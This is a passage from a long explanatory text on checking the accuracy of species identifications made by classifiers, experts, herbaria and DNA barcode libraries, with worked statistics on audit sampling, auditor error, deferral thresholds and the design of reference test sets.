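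Many published checks are too small to support strict claims. In the Nebraska study, *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities*, all 60 checked detections were correct for each of two species, the common nighthawk and the eastern kingbird. That supports a precision above 95%, but not above 99%. For the common grackle, 52 of 60 were correct, or 87%, with an interval from about 76% to 93%. The project accepted every detection of a species that scored at least 85% in the check, so the grackle may have passed by chance.

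*Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion*, a survey of forest owls, set a target of fewer than 1% false positives in each week. The researchers reviewed at least 200 randomly chosen hours of audio a year for each species.

### Why a general sample misses rare species

Clapp and colleagues drew 200 clips for each species, 5,800 in all, for the Olympic reviewer to check. This is a stratified sample, which divides the output into groups, or strata, and draws separately from each. If the 5,800 clips had been drawn at random from all 9.7 million labels, about 907 would have been labeled Pacific wren and only one or two rufous hummingbird, which had just 2,945 labels. The project would have known BirdNET's overall precision to within about a percentage point but learned almost nothing about its precision for the hummingbird. iNaturalist's random samples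 had the same problem with rare African insects.

A check in Gothenburg shows how much a general sample could have missed. In *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings*, Eldesoky, Gil and colleagues (2025) ran BirdNET on 10,691 hours of sound from 30 sites in the city, which gave 250,472 records of 206 species at a score threshold of 0.85. An ornithologist then listened to up to 50 recordings of each species, 5,007 in all. For 146 of the 206 species, every recording the ornithologist checked was a false positive.

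These false species had so few records that the final dataset still contains 239,597 of the original 250,472, or almost 96%. A simple random sample of 300 records would have included about 13 that Eldesoky and colleagues eventually removed, so the overall precision would have looked good even though seven in ten of the species names were false.

BirdNET had named another 132 species only at scores below 0.85. An ecologist picked out nine likely to occur at the study sites, including the skylark, the linnet and the reed bunting. The ornithologist listened to up to 50 recordings of each, 442 in total, and all were false positives. Filtering the results with a checklist of local birds would not have removed any of the nine species. Where all 50 recordings checked for a species were wrong, up to 6% of BirdNET's identifications of that species could still be correct, so the discarded records may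 include a few real skylarks.

Nobody could listen to the other 245,000 or so records above the threshold. Eldesoky and colleagues trained a second, simpler model on 2,496 records that the ornithologist had checked. This model used the species name, BirdNET's score and whether another detection of the same species came within nine seconds. They kept the unchecked records that it rated more likely right than wrong. This standard is lenient, and they suggest a cutoff of 0.83 for users who want as few false records as possible.

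### From 200 clips to a threshold

The Olympic review had a second purpose, which was to find the BirdNET score above which each species' labels could be trusted. The reviewer listened to random clips from the full range of scores and extra ones from 0.95 upwards, marked whether the named species was present, and counted doubtful clips as absent. Clapp and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each species, a curve that gives the probability of a correct label at any score:

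probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The fitting procedure finds the values of a and b that best match the reviewer's answers. The threshold is the score at which the curve reaches 95%, which is (2.94 − a) ÷ b. With invented values of a = −1 and b = 9.6, that is 3.94 ÷ 9.6 = 0.41. If the curve fits well, average precision above the threshold is higher than 95%, because clips right at the threshold have a 95% chance of being correct and those with higher scores have a better chance.

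| Species | Threshold | Labels before | Labels kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-breasted nuthatch | Below 0.1 | 660,600 | 660,600 | 100% |
| Pacific wren | 0.41 | 1,524,842 | 1,027,812 | 67% |
| Townsend's warbler | 0.87 | 818,191 | 46,607 | 6% |
| Rufous hummingbird | 0.995 | 2,945 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Black-throated gray warbler | 1.0 | 220,160 | 0 | 0% |

No single threshold would have suited both the wren and Townsend's warbler. A threshold of 0.41 would have kept many wrong warbler labels, and one of 0.87 would have discarded many good wren labels. The reviewer spent about five and a half hours on each species, including the two that had almost no usable labels. That time was useful because without the review, somebody might have drawn a map from 220,160 unreliable BirdNET labels for the warbler.

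Clapp and colleagues did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many real warbler songs were discarded with the other 94% of labels. They were studying how much each species sings through the season, and a steady undercount does little harm to that kind of study. But in a study of whether a species is present at a site, one false label can make an empty site look occupied.

A threshold can also become wrong during the season. For 8 of the 29 species, a model that included the date predicted whether an identification was correct better than the score alone did, so the same score was more reliable in some weeks than in others. However, in the checked clips, the thresholds removed most of the false positives behind this pattern.

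### Sampling by score

Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *All Thresholds Barred*, estimate the share of all clips that contain the species without using a score threshold. They sort the clips by score into four strata: the lowest half, the next quarter, the next eighth and the top eighth. An expert then checks 50 random clips from each. The researchers weight each stratum's result by the stratum's share of the archive, as in this example with invented counts.

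| Scores | Share of all clips | Species present, of 50 checked | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest half | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Next quarter | 25% | 2 | 1.0% |
| Next eighth | 12.5% | 15 | 3.75% |
| Top eighth | 12.5% | 45 | 11.25% |
| All | 100% | 62 of 200 | 16.0% |

The species is present in 62 of the 200 checked clips, or 31%. The weighted estimate for the archive is 16%, because the expert checked far more high-scoring clips than a simple random sample would contain.

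The expert spends half their time on the highest-scoring quarter of clips, where most of the real calls should be. In simulations, this gave smaller errors than dividing the clips into equal-sized strata, provided the classifier scored a random clip with the species above a random clip without it more than 75% of the time.

Rare species still take more work. For two common Hawaiian birds, checking 200 clips each was enough for a useful estimate. The Hawaiian petrel, an endangered seabird, called in about 0.9% of segments. An expert checked 800 segments for it, and every confirmed call was in the top stratum. The resulting estimate was also 0.9%.

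This figure was for the whole study and could not be applied to single sites. On Mauna Kea, annotators had found petrels in 19.2% of segments. Navine and colleagues tried two ways of applying the study-wide results there, which gave estimates of 6.8% and 97.2%. They think wind caused the errors, because the classifier seems to have associated it with petrels and the mountain tops were windy and otherwise quiet. In *Phenological shifts of low-latitude frogs over 15 years*, researchers avoided this problem by checking 200 detections of each species at every site and setting a separate threshold for each, but this meant that ten sites required ten times as much checking as one.

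### When the auditor misses errors

Experts also make mistakes, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. In *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) tested BirdNET against two experts who had identified every bird they could in 930 minutes of recordings from Munich. With its best settings, BirdNET reported two species that the experts had not listed. When the researchers listened again, the one house martin detection was wrong, but all 14 song thrush detections were right. The experts had missed the song thrush, so the first comparison had wrongly counted those detections as BirdNET's mistakes.

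An auditor, meaning a verifier who works through a verification sample, can reject a correct label or accept a wrong one. These mistakes affect the reported error rate in opposite directions. Suppose 5% of a classifier's labels are wrong and the auditor rejects 1% of the correct ones. If the auditor catches 90% of the errors:

Reported error rate = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.5%

If the auditor catches only 40% of them:

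Reported error rate = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.0%

The same classifier looks better with the weaker auditor. An auditor who caught no errors would report an error rate of about 1%, all of it false rejections. A project's published error rate could therefore fall when it loses its best specialists. Checking more clips makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the auditor's mistakes.

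Missed errors also weaken the 299-check test. An auditor who catches 40% of errors would need 748 clips without a rejection to show that precision exceeds 99%, and nobody would realise this without knowing the 40% figure. False rejections cause the opposite problem. With a 1% false-rejection rate, even a perfect classifier would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 checks with no rejections. It is therefore worth having a second expert examine every rejected clip, which takes little time because there are few of them, although this won't reveal errors the first expert accepted.

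If a project knows how well its auditors perform, it can correct the figure:

True error rate = (reported rate − false-rejection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-rejection rate)

For the weaker auditor, this gives (0.0295 − 0.01) ÷ (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.05, the true 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for software that grades language models' answers.

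The correction requires estimates of how often the auditor catches errors and how often they reject correct labels, taken from cases where better evidence has settled the true species. The auditor must also perform as well in the real audit as in those cases, and the first rate must be much higher than the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when the two rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero and the result becomes unstable.

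Small tests of the auditor aren't enough. Suppose the weaker auditor caught 40 of 100 known errors. Its detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%, which would put the corrected error rate anywhere from 6.7% down to 4.0%. The false-rejection rate is harder to pin down. One rejection among 100 correct clips is compatible with a rate above 5%. The auditor rejected only 3% of all clips, so with a rate that high the formula gives a negative number of errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating one of the rates for a film catalogue, and three of four corrected figures fell below zero.

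### Blind repeats and planted errors

A project can estimate its auditors' detection rates by having two of them check the same clips without seeing each other's answers. Suppose auditor A finds 40 wrong labels and auditor B finds 30, including 20 that A also found. A caught 20 of the 30 errors that B found, which suggests that A detects 67% of errors. B caught 20 of the 40 that A found, which suggests a rate of 50%. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 errors. The two auditors found 50 different errors, so they missed about ten.

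This works only if the auditors miss errors independently. Two people who learned from the same field guide may confuse the same two warbler species, and their agreement would then make both seem more accurate than they are. Giving an auditor the same clip again a month later tests only consistency, because the auditor can make the same mistake both times.

Planted errors avoid that weakness. The organiser takes clips whose species is known for certain, gives them wrong names and mixes them into the sample without telling the auditor which ones they are. Correctly named clips of the same quality are used to measure how often the auditor rejects a correct name. At the Olympic speed, an auditor could check 100 planted errors in less than three hours.

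The planted errors have to resemble the classifier's real ones. A crow labelled as a wren is too obvious to test the auditors, so the organiser should use confusions found in earlier audits, with similar classifier scores and background noise. This requires someone who knows which species are easily confused, as well as reliably identified recordings. For species groups that have neither, nobody can tell whether the auditors catch 90% of errors or 40%.

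The Olympic reviewer had to decide whether a particular species was present, which is quicker than naming a bird unaided but reveals the suggested answer. A reasonable compromise is to have the auditor name the species unaided in a random subset of the sample, and compare the error rates from the two methods.

### Letting the classifier decide the easy cases

In selective classification, a classifier decides some cases and defers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If the classifier decides 700 of 1,000 images and gets seven wrong, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 1%. Raising the confidence threshold for deciding a case reduces coverage and usually reduces selective risk.

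In October 2026, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues tried this in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* on diatoms, the algae that had almost no British volunteers left by 2008. They used 35,447 microscope images of 759 taxa from French regional atlases, with fewer than ten images each for hundreds of the taxa. They trained a neural network on 25,522 images, kept 2,835 for calibration and tested it on the remaining 7,090.

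After calibration, answers with a score of 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time. To measure how far a classifier's scores are from its actual accuracy, researchers group its answers by score, compare the average score in each group with the share of right answers, and average the gaps. Before calibration, the diatom network had an average gap of 11.7 percentage points, mostly because its scores were too high.

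N'gadi and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the gap between the network's scores and its accuracy. A network computes a raw number for each category, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by a constant before the conversion, and a constant above 1 makes the scores less extreme. The best value on the calibration images was 2.12. With only two categories and raw numbers 4 apart, this would lower the top score from 0.98 to 0.87. The network still names the same species because the order of the categories doesn't change. The average gap fell to 5.5 points.

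They then set the threshold at 0.934. The network classified 66.2% of the test images itself, and the other 33.8%, about 2,400 images, would go to an expert. Its macro-F1 was 99.01% on the images it kept, compared with 90.35% when it classified every image. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is its average over taxa.)

The expert would mostly confirm correct names. The network's accuracy over all test images was 95%, so it misnamed roughly 355 of them. Even if all of these were deferred, about 85% of the names the expert saw would be correct. The system still reduces the work by two-thirds, but an expert who sees so many correct suggestions may start to accept them too easily.

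### How far to trust the 99%

The calibration set had fewer than four images per taxon on average, and many rare taxa may have had none. The temperature and the threshold therefore describe the collection as a whole and give little information about any one rare diatom. N'gadi and colleagues had also used these images to decide which version of the network to keep, so they didn't choose the threshold on entirely new images. Showing a precision above 99% for every taxon separately would take about 227,000 accepted images without an error, more than six times the number in the whole collection.

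N'gadi and colleagues could have used an existing algorithm that searches for a threshold at which selective risk stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, but they used a simpler procedure. Even the algorithm's formal guarantee would cover only the average over images like those in the calibration set. Atlas images are probably cleaner than a routine river sample, which also contains broken shells, debris and species that aren't on the list.

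The network deferred every test image of some rare taxa, including *Aulacoseira ambigua*, so the 99.01% figure doesn't measure how well it identifies them. For those taxa, the system depends entirely on an expert who knows them.

An expert who reviews only low-confidence identifications also never sees the confident errors. If the Gothenburg project had accepted every identification with a confidence score above 0.85 and sent only the rest to the ornithologist, it would have published the records of all 146 false species.

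### The random audit that deferral needs

Experts can't estimate the error rate of the accepted cases from the deferred ones, because the system deferred those for being difficult. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies and found the same problem in active learning, where the model chooses which examples an expert labels next. Examples chosen this way help to train a model, but an error rate calculated from them is too high, and a threshold fitted to them won't suit the rest of the data.

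McEwen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to divide the expert's time between training and validation, and drawing the validation cases separately so that they represent the whole output. Few if any of the studies they reviewed had counted the effort of labelling validation cases. They call corrections for bias in how cases are selected fragile, because many programs take only the most uncertain cases and give the others no chance of selection.

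For a system like the diatom classifier, the extra audit would add about 9% to the expert's work. Out of 10,000 specimens, the network would accept 6,620 and defer 3,380 to the expert, who would also check a random 299 of the accepted ones. Finding no errors in that sample would support an overall error rate below 1% among the accepted specimens. If some of the 299 were wrong, the project team would learn that the threshold was too low before publishing the other 6,321 names.

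Such an audit still misses rare taxa, for the same reason that a general sample of bird records does. The project could check at least a few accepted specimens under every rare name and weight the results by how common each name is in the output. It should also repeat the audit after retraining the classifier or moving to a new river, because the old error rate may no longer apply.

### Combining few human labels with many machine labels

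Some statistical methods use the classifier's whole output without assuming that it is right. The best known, prediction-powered inference, takes the classifier's estimate for the full archive and corrects it by the average difference between expert and classifier in a random sample. Suppose a classifier reports a bird in 20% of 100,000 clips. An expert checks 400 random clips and hears the bird in 16% of them, while the classifier reports it in 21%. The classifier's rate in the sample is 5 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the archive is 15%.

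Estimate = 20% + (16% − 21%) = 15%

The expert's sample alone would have given 16%. The classifier's results indicate that, by chance, the bird was slightly more common in this sample than in the archive, and the method adjusts for that. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is biased. A project can also give the classifier's figures less weight when they are poor. With the best weight and a correlation of 0.8 between classifier and expert, 400 checks give about the same precision as 1,100 checks without the classifier. If the classifier's answers carry no information, a project needs as many checks as it would without the classifier, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

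A project that already samples by score may gain little from this. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the options on sets of language-model answers that people had already judged. They divided the answers into ten score ranges and sampled each in proportion to its size. In their main tests, adding the best fixed correction then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Checking a larger share of some ranges than of others sometimes helped much more, but it could make the estimate worse when answers with confident scores were often wrong.

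*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns about checking mainly the cases where the model is uncertain. In one of its examples, this did worse than choosing cases uniformly at random. The paper proposes mixing the two methods according to how well the uncertainty scores predict real errors. A biologist with a new classifier doesn't yet know how well its scores predict errors, so proportional sampling within score ranges seems the safer way to begin.

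*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) presents ACORN, a method for choosing which recordings an expert should check. ACORN estimates the probability that a species lives at each site and how that probability depends on conditions such as elevation. It treats a classifier score as uncertain evidence and replaces it with the expert's answer once there is one. At each step, it picks the recordings whose answers should most reduce the uncertainty about these ecological conclusions. A project can stop when no remaining recording is expected to add much information, or when new answers no longer change the results.

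On bird recordings, 60 checks per species were enough for the typical species to reach a set level of agreement with the fully labelled data on each of four measures. Checking the highest-scoring recordings first took up to 175 checks. Each recording lasted ten minutes, so 60 checks took 10 hours, compared with 217 hours to hear all 1,302 recordings. For camera traps, the time fell from 125.4 hours to 3.5.

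These savings come from a simulation in which a program supplied stored labels in place of an expert. Haucke and colleagues tested only the 50 most common birds and the 25 most common camera-trap species. A monitoring programme might therefore use ACORN for its common species and spend the hours it saves on the rare ones. The programme would still need a random sample to report an error rate, because ACORN selects unrepresentative recordings by design.

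All of these methods treat the expert's answer as correct. If 5% of labels are wrong and the auditor catches 40% of the errors, prediction-powered inference will tend toward an estimated error rate of 2%, the same as the auditor's work alone would give. Adding more machine labels will only narrow the confidence interval around that underestimate.

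## Reference collections and DNA libraries as the standard of comparison

Later specialists can correct an expert's mistake if somebody kept the specimen. A collector named Enslin caught a female cuckoo wasp in Würzburg, Germany, in July 1953, and in 1959 W. Linsenmaier identified it as *Chrysura laevigata*. A later list of Central European cuckoo wasps counted the species as German because of that one insect. O. Niehuis and P. Rosa recently re-examined the wasp and found that it was *Chrysura dichroa*, according to *DNA Barcoding of German Cuckoo Wasps*. They could do this because it is still in Linsenmaier's collection in Lucerne as a voucher specimen.

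### Why a label or a photograph is often not enough

A museum specimen's label gives the identification without the evidence for it. *Sharing taxonomic expertise between natural history collections using image recognition* (Greeff and Caspers, 2022) points out that the label often omits the identifier's name as well. The name matters because the people who identify museum specimens range from novices to world specialists.

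DNA records can have the same weakness. GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, has two sequences labeled as the snail *Neripteron violaceum* that are only about 90% identical, so they may come from different species. The associated publications contain no pictures or descriptions of the snails, so *Molecular phylogenetic analysis of Neritona juttingae* leaves the conflict unresolved.

For some groups, a photograph is enough to check an identification. In *Questionable Species Names for Distinct Species Clusters*, Yakimenko, Romanovich and Lukhtanov (2025) used photographs of two *Colias* butterflies with the same DNA barcode to confirm that both were correctly named. But in *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age*, Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) describe *Radomaniola*, a genus of freshwater snails 2 to 4 mm long whose species differ mainly in DNA and subtle anatomy. To see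 this anatomy, an expert has to break the shell and dissect the animal. A photograph of the shell cannot replace the dissection, and each voucher specimen can be dissected only once.

A type specimen determines which species a name belongs to. *Phora convergens*, a small scuttle fly, may be two species, because its DNA barcodes fall into two clusters. If taxonomists split it, the species that includes the type will keep the name and the other will need a new one. To check whether a museum has put the right name on its other flies, somebody still has to compare them with the type.

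### What remains when the expert has gone

A herbarium sheet can record identifications made over several generations. J. Louis collected a wild ginger in 1938 and identified only its family. In 1945 W. Mullenders named it *Aframomum alboviolaceum*. In 1976 J. M. Lock decided that it fitted no known species and gave only its genus. In 2014 D. J. Harris and A. Wortley recognised it as a new species, *Aframomum lutarium*. *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections* (Goodwin, Harris and colleagues, 2015) reconstructs this history from the slips on the sheet.

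The collection had preserved the plant and everyone's opinion of it, including Lock's doubt, but not the ability to judge them. For 38 years after Lock, nobody gave the plant a species name. A collection therefore allows new specialists to resume the work of earlier ones, but a project still needs specialists in the meantime.

### Wrong names in herbaria

Goodwin and colleagues traced every name that botanists had given to more than 4,500 specimens of African gingers in 40 herbaria in 21 countries. They compared those names with the ones in a new monograph, a full expert revision of the group. Before the monograph, at least 58% of the specimens had the wrong name.

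"Wrong" here includes misidentified plants, plants identified only to genus or family, and plants under a synonym, an old name for the right species. The share of plants mistaken for a different species must therefore be lower than 58%. A synonym is easy to correct from a list. A genus name is incomplete rather than false, but a sheet labelled only *Aframomum* can't be used to check a classifier's species names.

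The same study also checked the names of dipterocarps, a family of tropical trees, by comparing duplicates. Botanists often divide one plant among several herbaria, and Goodwin and colleagues found 9,222 dipterocarp collections with specimens in at least two of nine herbaria. In 29.1% of these, the herbaria had different names for the same collection, so at least one name was wrong or out of date. A specialist had recently revised the dipterocarps of part of Borneo, but herbaria don't automatically update their labels when a revision comes out.

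Goodwin and colleagues conclude from these groups and a check of morning glory names that more than half of all tropical plant specimens may have wrong names. That is a large extrapolation, but they give a plausible reason: most tropical groups have had no full revision in fifty years, while the number of specimens doubled between 1970 and 2000. Even people who work with a collection every day can apparently misjudge its error rate badly. A botanist writing for the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh (RBGE) would have guessed about 20% before the study and now thinks the figure is well over half.

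### Wrong names in DNA libraries

For most animals, a barcode is a stretch of 658 DNA letters from one mitochondrial gene. The Barcode of Life Data System (BOLD), the main library of such barcodes, uses an algorithm to group similar sequences into clusters that roughly correspond to species. It then suggests the names that earlier contributors, some of whom have no taxonomic training, gave to the matching records.

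Yakimenko and colleagues tested the two steps separately on 75 butterfly species from the Volga region of Russia. The barcodes formed 76 distinct clusters, 74 of which matched species the researchers had identified by appearance. BOLD was much less reliable at naming the clusters, giving a single correct species name for 35 (46%) and a problematic answer for the other 41. Misidentified records in the library caused 56% of the problems. Most of the rest came from species with similar barcodes or from unsettled taxonomy.

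Yakimenko and colleagues counted an answer as problematic whenever BOLD gave it less than 100% confidence, so not every problematic answer was wrong. For the dingy skipper, the search returned nine correctly named butterflies and one record labelled as a butterfly from another family. That would mislead few users, but nobody could correct the odd record from its wing pattern because BOLD had no picture of the specimen.

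The scuttle flies gave a similar result. In *Megabarcoding dark taxa*, Vihavainen, Kiljunen and colleagues (2025) examined 843 Finnish flies from every genus they had caught except *Megaselia*, which is too large and difficult. BOLD's names agreed with theirs for only 68%, mainly because the library contained many misidentifications. After they corrected the library, agreement rose to 100%. Barcodes can therefore separate these species, but the 100% figure is not an independent test because they used the same flies to make the corrections.

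Researchers found that one fly's barcode matched *Metopina oligoneura*, although the fly plainly belonged to a different genus. They still had the sequenced fly, so they recognised the barcode as contamination and excluded it. With only the sequence, they would have recorded the wrong species.

Leray, Knowlton and colleagues (2019) present GenBank as far more reliable in *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research*. They grouped 4.7 million animal sequences by similarity and looked for groups that contained more than one genus, family or order. By this test, about 0.05% of sequences were assigned to the wrong order and between 0.73% and 3.47% to the wrong genus. The test can't detect a mistake that every sequence in a group shares, and the researchers did not look for species-level errors. A study of the Smithsonian's reptile tissues, *DNA barcoding of the National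 Museum of Natural History reptile tissue holdings*, describes both databases as considerably less accurate for species than for genera.

The low rate in GenBank and the high one for butterflies also measure different things. Leray and colleagues counted wrong records, while Yakimenko and colleagues counted clusters with at least one problem. Suppose 3% of a library's records have wrong names, scattered at random, and a search returns the 25 closest matches. The chance that at least one has a wrong name is:

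1 − 0.97²⁵ = 53%

A library can therefore have the correct name on nearly all its records and still return conflicting names in half of all searches. The most common name is usually the safest choice. In the mixed groups that Leray and colleagues examined, it was correct 95% of the time.

Many species have no DNA barcode. Buckley, Dopheide and colleagues (2026), in *Prospects for Complete DNA Barcode Coverage of the New Zealand Insect Fauna*, found barcodes for 18% of the country's 13,959 described insect species. Coverage was 59% for introduced insects and 12% for native ones, so the library is more useful to a border inspector than to someone surveying a native forest.

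### An expert and a library check each other

Non-biting midges are good indicators of water quality, but surveys often omit them because they are so numerous and hard to identify. In *Facing the infinity*, Chimeno, Rulik and colleagues (2023) sorted 4,549 midges from a site in north-east Germany into groups by appearance and selected voucher specimens from each group. Viktor Baranov, a midge specialist and co-author, identified these under a microscope, and a laboratory sequenced their DNA barcodes. The study compared his identifications with the barcodes for 294 midges.

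| Result | Midges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict between expert and DNA | 191 | 65% |
| Different names, and the expert was wrong | 27 | 9% |
| DNA gave the more precise answer | 36 | 12% |
| The expert gave the more precise answer | 40 | 14% |

Nearly all of Baranov's 27 mistakes were between close relatives. Most involved males, which are supposed to be easier to identify than females. Baranov spent about 500 hours on the identifications, compared with 63 for the DNA work, and thought that errors had increased as the identifications went on. In the 40 cases where the expert did better, BOLD either had no public record to match or returned conflicting names.

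Identification by anatomy and identification by DNA could correct each other because they fail for different reasons. A tired specialist may misjudge a tiny feature of a midge's anatomy, but the midge's DNA is unaffected, just as a contaminated DNA sample doesn't change what the midge looks like. If the expert is wrong on 9% of midges and the DNA library, independently, on 5%, both will be wrong on 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.45% of them. Even then they will often give different names, which shows that at least one is wrong.

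That protection disappears if the library's names came from the same expert, or from people who confuse the same species. The library and the expert will then agree on the wrong name, and the error would be among the 191 midges without a conflict. Chimeno and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing their sequences with public records that other midge taxonomists had identified from the insects' anatomy. They ignored records that were named by a BOLD match or didn't state an identification method.

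Names from BOLD matches can create a feedback loop like the one on iNaturalist. If someone names a fly by matching it to a misidentified record, the fly's own record repeats the mistake, and Vihavainen and colleagues warn that this is how mistakes become established. In New Zealand, contributors had named most insect records by matching DNA, usually only to family, and records with a species name generally don't include how the species was identified. A user can't tell whether ten matching records come from ten separate examinations or from one examination whose result was copied to the other nine.

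In *Exploring Machine Learning for the Curation of DNA Barcode Reference Libraries*, a study of marine fish, Fontes, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) look for independent support when records in the same cluster have different species names. In one example, a cluster has 95 records of species A, which ten people identified from specimens in several institutions, and five of species B, which one person identified from material in a single institution. They would accept A and treat B as doubtful. If the split were 55 to 45, with many people identifying each species, they would treat all 100 records as doubtful.

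They labelled 52,207 records this way and trained programs to imitate their decisions. The best program agreed with them on 92.1% of records. This measures how well it copied their judgement, which was based on the records' data, not on examining the fish. Counting the people who identified a specimen is a sensible way to choose which vouchers to re-examine first, but ten people who used the same faulty key could all make the same mistake and still be counted separately.

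### Fewer new specimens and more pictures

The world's natural history collections contain between two and four billion specimens, but they are growing more slowly. In *Global sampling decline erodes science potential of natural history collections*, Forbes, Young and Thrall (2025) analysed about 160 million specimen records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility by collection year. The last column of the table shows their forecast of how large the decline will look in 2033, after museums have entered more of their backlog.

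| Group | Peak years | Later years | Fall in specimens per year | Forecast for 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chordates (mostly vertebrates) | 1964–1968 | 2010–2019 | 47.0% | 46.0% |
| Plants | 1980–1984 | 2010–2019 | 43.0% | 35.3% |
| Arthropods | 2008–2012 | 2015–2019 | 27.3% | 27.8% |

The forecast matters because the records don't show when a specimen entered a collection or database, so some of the apparent fall is just delay. Delay seems most likely to explain the arthropod figure, since insects take a long time to sort and many have no name yet. For vertebrates and plants, the decline has lasted too long to be mainly a backlog. The count covers only new specimens, so it doesn't show how many existing collections have closed or moved to another institution.

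Forbes and colleagues suggest several causes for the decline in collecting but don't test them. These include tight budgets, stricter permits, public unease about killing vertebrates and the availability of other data, such as sound recordings and volunteers' photographs. The researchers want museums to choose new specimens more carefully, without returning to the old level of collecting. For checking classifiers, the decline matters most where species are moving or changing, because a voucher from 1965 can't show what lives at a site now. Less collecting also means fewer people learn to collect, curate and identify specimens.

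Access to existing specimens has improved. In June 2026 the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, announced that it had finished digitising its 7.4 million plant and fungus specimens. *London botanic gardens digitizes 7 million specimens* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that 100 staff and 42 volunteers did the work over four years with four cameras. The project cost £15 million, or about £2 a specimen. Anyone can see the pictures, including the labels, for free. The British government has also begun a ten-year, £155.6 million programme to help other collections do the same.

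Digitised collections meet one of the needs that Goodwin and colleagues identified, because a specialist can no longer visit every herbarium that has relevant plants. A botanist in Cameroon can now look at an image of a ginger specimen held at Kew and tell Kew if its name is wrong. But a photograph reproduces the name on the sheet, right or wrong, and may not show the feature that separates two species. Greeff and Caspers warn that digitising misidentified specimens carries risk. They propose that museums share images their own specialists have checked, so that a museum without a beetle specialist could train software on another museum's beetle images.

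### Building a fixed test set

The same kind of collaboration could produce a fixed test set of well-identified organisms, which a project would use to test every new version of a classifier. A voucher specimen should support the label on each picture. If the classifier identifies organisms from field photographs, somebody should photograph each organism alive before collecting it, because a pressed plant looks quite different from a growing one. Where the law or ethics rules out collecting, the project can use a tissue sample and several close photographs instead, but it should record that this evidence is weaker.

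The best person to label the set is a specialist who has recently revised the group. A second specialist should also name each organism, and neither should see the other's answer or the classifier's. A DNA match adds a third independent identification if other people named the library's records. When the specialists can't agree on a species, they should keep the organism in the set under its genus, since removing every difficult case would make the test too easy. This takes a lot of time. Baranov's 500 hours for 331 vouchers come to about an hour and a half each, so two specialists at that pace could need 900 hours for a set of 300 midges.

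The project should take its test pictures from sites that contributed no training data. Vetter and colleagues had 697 snails from 31 sites, with only one species at each site, so a simple program could identify every snail's species from the site's coordinates, climate and elevation alone. They removed those variables and trained a classifier on shell images, shell measurements and broader facts about each site, such as its country. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 on snails from sites in the training data, but the score fell as low as 0.14 on snails from new sites.

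Duplicate specimens create a similar problem for plants. More than a third of the dipterocarp specimens that Goodwin and colleagues examined had a duplicate in another of the nine herbaria. If a developer trains a classifier on Kew's specimen of a plant and tests it on Edinburgh's duplicate, the test plant was in effect already in the training data. The project should exclude from training everything that came from the same collecting event as a test specimen.

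The test pictures should also stay offline, since developers routinely train on whatever is public. One institution could hold the set, run each classifier on it and publish only the scores. It should limit the number of attempts, because a developer who tests fifty versions and keeps the best will get a score that is partly luck. Outside experts can't spot wrong labels in a secret set, so the institution could release part of it each year for them to check and replace that part with new material.

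The names of the organisms in the test set will change. Among the large groups of GenBank sequences that Leray and colleagues checked, 55% of the wrong genus and family labels had been correct when entered, but taxonomists had since revised the names. The test set needs dated entries like the slips on Louis's ginger, with each new name added beside the old one. It also needs a version number that is published with every score. When names change, the institution should score the old and new classifiers on the same version. Otherwise a classifier could appear to get worse only because a plant had been renamed.

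A clerk can update the set from a list when taxonomists only change a name, but when they split a species, a specialist has to re-examine the vouchers and decide which new species each one belongs to. If nobody can do that, the institution should score those organisms only at the level above, as a single unseparated group.

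## Training and keeping people who can verify

Someone who can re-examine old voucher specimens after taxonomists split a species has usually spent years learning the group. Many people would like to start learning. When London's Natural History Museum offered 15 paid one-year traineeships in identification, more than 700 people applied, according to West, who managed the project. Giving trainees specimens, a mentor and enough corrected practice is harder than attracting applicants.

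### From beginner to verifier

McCulloch, in *Supporting youth in solving the taxonomic impediment*, describes trying to learn springtails as a teenager in Britain. McCulloch had recorded almost 4,000 species of all kinds by 18, but got lost in the terminology of the springtail keys and had hardly anyone to ask. Only a small fraction of the about 250 British springtail species can be identified without a compound microscope. For many of the smaller moths, a beginner also needs specialist books that cost £100 to £200 each and may cover a single family.

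Courses can help with the first steps. Bell's *BioLinks Freshwater Invertebrate Training* describes how BioLinks, a British project on invertebrates, arranged its training in stages. The training began with community events and natural history, continued through three levels of identification course and a very advanced one, and ended with workshops for future trainers.

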